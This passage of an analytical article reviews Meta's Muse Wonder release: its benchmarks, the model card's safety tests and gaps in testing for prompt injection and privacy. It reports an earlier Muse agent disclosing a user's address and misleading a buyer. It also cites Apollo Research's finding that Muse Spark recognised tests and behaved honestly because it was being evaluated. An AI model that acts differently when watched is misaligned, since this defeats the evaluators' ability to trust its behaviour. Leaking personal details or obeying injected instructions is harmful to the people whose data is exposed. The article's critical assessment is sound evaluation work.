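Meta tests Active Focus with FocusBench, which Pogorelec describes as a test of persistence in changing environments, and with SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. Riley reports SWE-Marathon scores of 57.5% for Muse Wonder Full and 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and notes Meta's caution that the comparison is not controlled. The official leaderboard shows a smaller lead. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean analysis of the release, gives 53.1% for Muse Wonder Full and 51.3% for second-placed Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores are evidence that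 the model can finish long jobs, but they do not show whether it asks at the right moments. A benchmark that counts only finished work could even penalise a model for stopping to ask.

### What the safety tests cover

In its 13-page model card, Meta assesses whether people could misuse the model for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, and whether humans could lose control of it. Riley reports that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, would reach the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. After adding safeguards, including further training and classifiers, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" in all three areas.

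That rating is about catastrophes. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an earlier version of the rules behind such assessments, covers the same three areas and focuses on "severe, large-scale outcomes". An agent that sends one person's address to one buyer would fall far below that threshold. The cybersecurity rating assesses how much the model could help an attacker, so it does not cover the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker fools the model.

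Neither Riley nor Pogorelec mentions a test of prompt injection, unauthorised actions or everyday disclosure of personal data. The closest thing to an honesty test in their accounts is a legal benchmark that passes a piece of work only if it meets every criterion and clears checks for made-up content. Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of the tasks, compared with 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its best rival. That high failure rate matters for anyone who asks it to explain a lease, one of the uses Meta advertises.

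Meta has tested these behaviours in earlier models. According to its table of contents, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* is more than 110 pages long, with about seven pages on prompt injection and a section on contextual privacy. Contextual privacy usually means whether a model shares information only where that fits the setting it came from. For example, a doctor's letter may belong in a message to an insurer but not in one to a landlord. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also includes tests of prompt injection against agents.

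| What Meta could test | Muse Spark reports | Accounts of the Muse Wonder card |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; loss of control | Covered | "Moderate or lower" with safeguards |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Covered | No test mentioned |
| Sharing personal information in the wrong setting | Covered | No test mentioned |
| Honesty and made-up answers | Covered | No honesty score mentioned; the card admits to inaccurate responses |
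| Requests with an unclear intent | Covered | No test mentioned |

Meta promised "a full report with additional safety evaluations" soon after the release but does not appear to have published it by early December, almost eight weeks later. If the report repeats the Muse Spark tests, it could show whether Muse Wonder is better at keeping information private than its predecessor, the comparison that matters most to Muse's users.

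Good scores would still not prove that Muse Wonder protects privacy in use. Meta had tested the original Muse Spark for contextual privacy, and a later version of that model ran the agent that gave away Robb's address. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test than they do in ordinary use, such as answering a buyer's question about a keyboard. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a version of Muse Spark shortly before its release and found that the model recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had observed. It often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

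### Meta's "most aligned model to date"

Meta calls Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" in a research post that Pogorelec quotes. An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. The claim compares Muse Wonder only with Meta's earlier models, and it may well be true, since Meta had months of complaints about Muse Spark to learn from. But without the full report, readers cannot tell how large the improvement is or how Meta measured it.

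A better model could also cause more total harm if people trust it with more. If Muse Wonder overshares half as often per message as Muse Spark, but users let it send three times as many messages, the number of disclosures rises by 50%.

More specifically, Meta claims that it trained the model "to avoid sharing private information without permission". This addresses the right problem, but much depends on what counts as permission. A model could follow its training perfectly and still send Robb's address if it treats his two earlier approvals as consent. To prevent this, Meta would have to train it to check whether a permission covers the particular detail, recipient and moment.

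The claim is also about sharing, so it does not cover Aten's objection that Muse had read his messages at all. The permission would presumably come from the user, not from people like Nadia.

According to Pogorelec, Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions. This suggests that Meta would not rely on training alone when an action cannot be undone. The recommendation is consistent with Meta's claims about training, since even a well-trained model will sometimes make mistakes.

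Taken literally, the advice is stricter than the permissions Robb saw in September. An agent that followed it would have asked Robb before sending his address, even after he had chosen "Allow Always", because he could not take it back once it was sent.

### What a better model can and cannot fix

Muse Wonder could help most where the agent has legitimate access and uses it badly. A model with better judgement would tell the roofer that Thursday works without adding that the house will be empty all week. It would tell Usman that it needed to check with the seller instead of claiming that Robb was home. It might also refuse more hidden instructions in web pages and emails, although Meta still needs to show how many.

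Muse Wonder could do little about flaws in the surrounding software. Neither Wardle's attack nor NebuSec's depended on fooling the model, so similar new flaws would threaten Muse in the same way even if it ran on Muse Wonder.

A careful model may use less access than its permissions allow. But Full Disk Access remains as broad as before, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use all of it. Only a narrower permission limits what the attacker can reach.

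A better model could make one privacy risk worse. If it follows instructions more faithfully and remembers more, it will presumably write fuller and more accurate pages about the people in its user's life. Tom may find this useful, but Nadia would have more to lose if someone copied the page about her. A new model also doesn't change Meta's instructions or data policy.

Meta also plans to give Muse Wonder to subscribers first, and the price helps explain why. Park reports that developers pay $20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for its output, about 4.7 times the price for Muse Spark 1.3. Free users have just as much private data in their inboxes as subscribers, but they may have to wait longer for a model that handles it more carefully.

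### Using Muse Wonder outside Muse

Developers can already build their own agents with Muse Wonder through Meta's API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its replies. The API doesn't include the rest of Muse, such as the virtual machine, the credential store and the Sentinel that Sheasha describes, so a developer whose agent reads email has to supply equivalent protections.

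A small travel company might use Muse Wonder to build an agent that reads customers' booking emails. If the model outputs a command to forward a message, the company's program can run the command, request the customer's approval or reject it. If the program runs every command it receives, the model's training is the only protection against a malicious email. The company's agent may be safer than Muse because handling only bookings requires far less access, but it may also be much less safe because small companies rarely have several security teams.

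Park reports that Meta does not train on prompts or responses from Muse Wonder's pay-as-you-go API. Muse Code subscriptions use a "contributor mode" by default, in which subscribers get more usage and Meta trains future models on their code and conversations. Subscribers can turn this mode off, and Park advises teams that work with company code to check the setting before they subscribe.

A company that promises not to train on user data can still keep it. The Stochastic Parrot tried to test Muse Wonder through a connection that allows only services with zero data retention, but the connection rejected the request. This suggests that Muse Wonder did not qualify as a zero-retention service through that connection, at least on the day after its release.

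### Launch coverage and independent tests

Much of the launch coverage was about whether Meta had caught up with its rivals. Riley focuses on benchmarks and the card's risk ratings. Keverenge explains that Muse can draw on personal information and treats Muse Wonder as Meta's attempt to compete with OpenAI and Google. Pogorelec pays the most attention to privacy, noting that such agents may handle messages, calendars and private documents, then relays Meta's statement about how it trained the model. None of the three reports how often Muse Wonder overshares or mentions asking Meta for that figure. All three wrote within a day of the release, before they could have tried the model inside Muse.

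Outside tests since then have mostly measured capability. The Stochastic Parrot never got to test Muse Wonder, and its 24-question memory test was too easy to be useful, since all four other models it tried answered every question correctly.

The Rundown University's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026), a guide for people who use AI at work, came closer to testing whether the model asks for input when it should. Its writers gave Muse Wonder a brief for a workshop, changed the attendance, and then added a requirement that made the original plan impossible. They wanted the model to explain the conflict and ask what could change, and its answer passed their checks. This is mildly encouraging, because a model that invents a way around an impossible schedule might also make up a seller's location. But the test was a single conversation in Muse Code, where the model had no tools, inbox access or confidential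 information it could disclose.

A proper test would not be difficult once subscribers can confirm that Muse Wonder is running their agent. Researchers could fill an account with invented secrets, connect its email and calendar, and write to it as buyers, colleagues and relatives. They could then count how often a secret reached the wrong person and repeat the test with Muse Spark. Robb ran a rough version of this test in September and found a failure with help from only a few friends.
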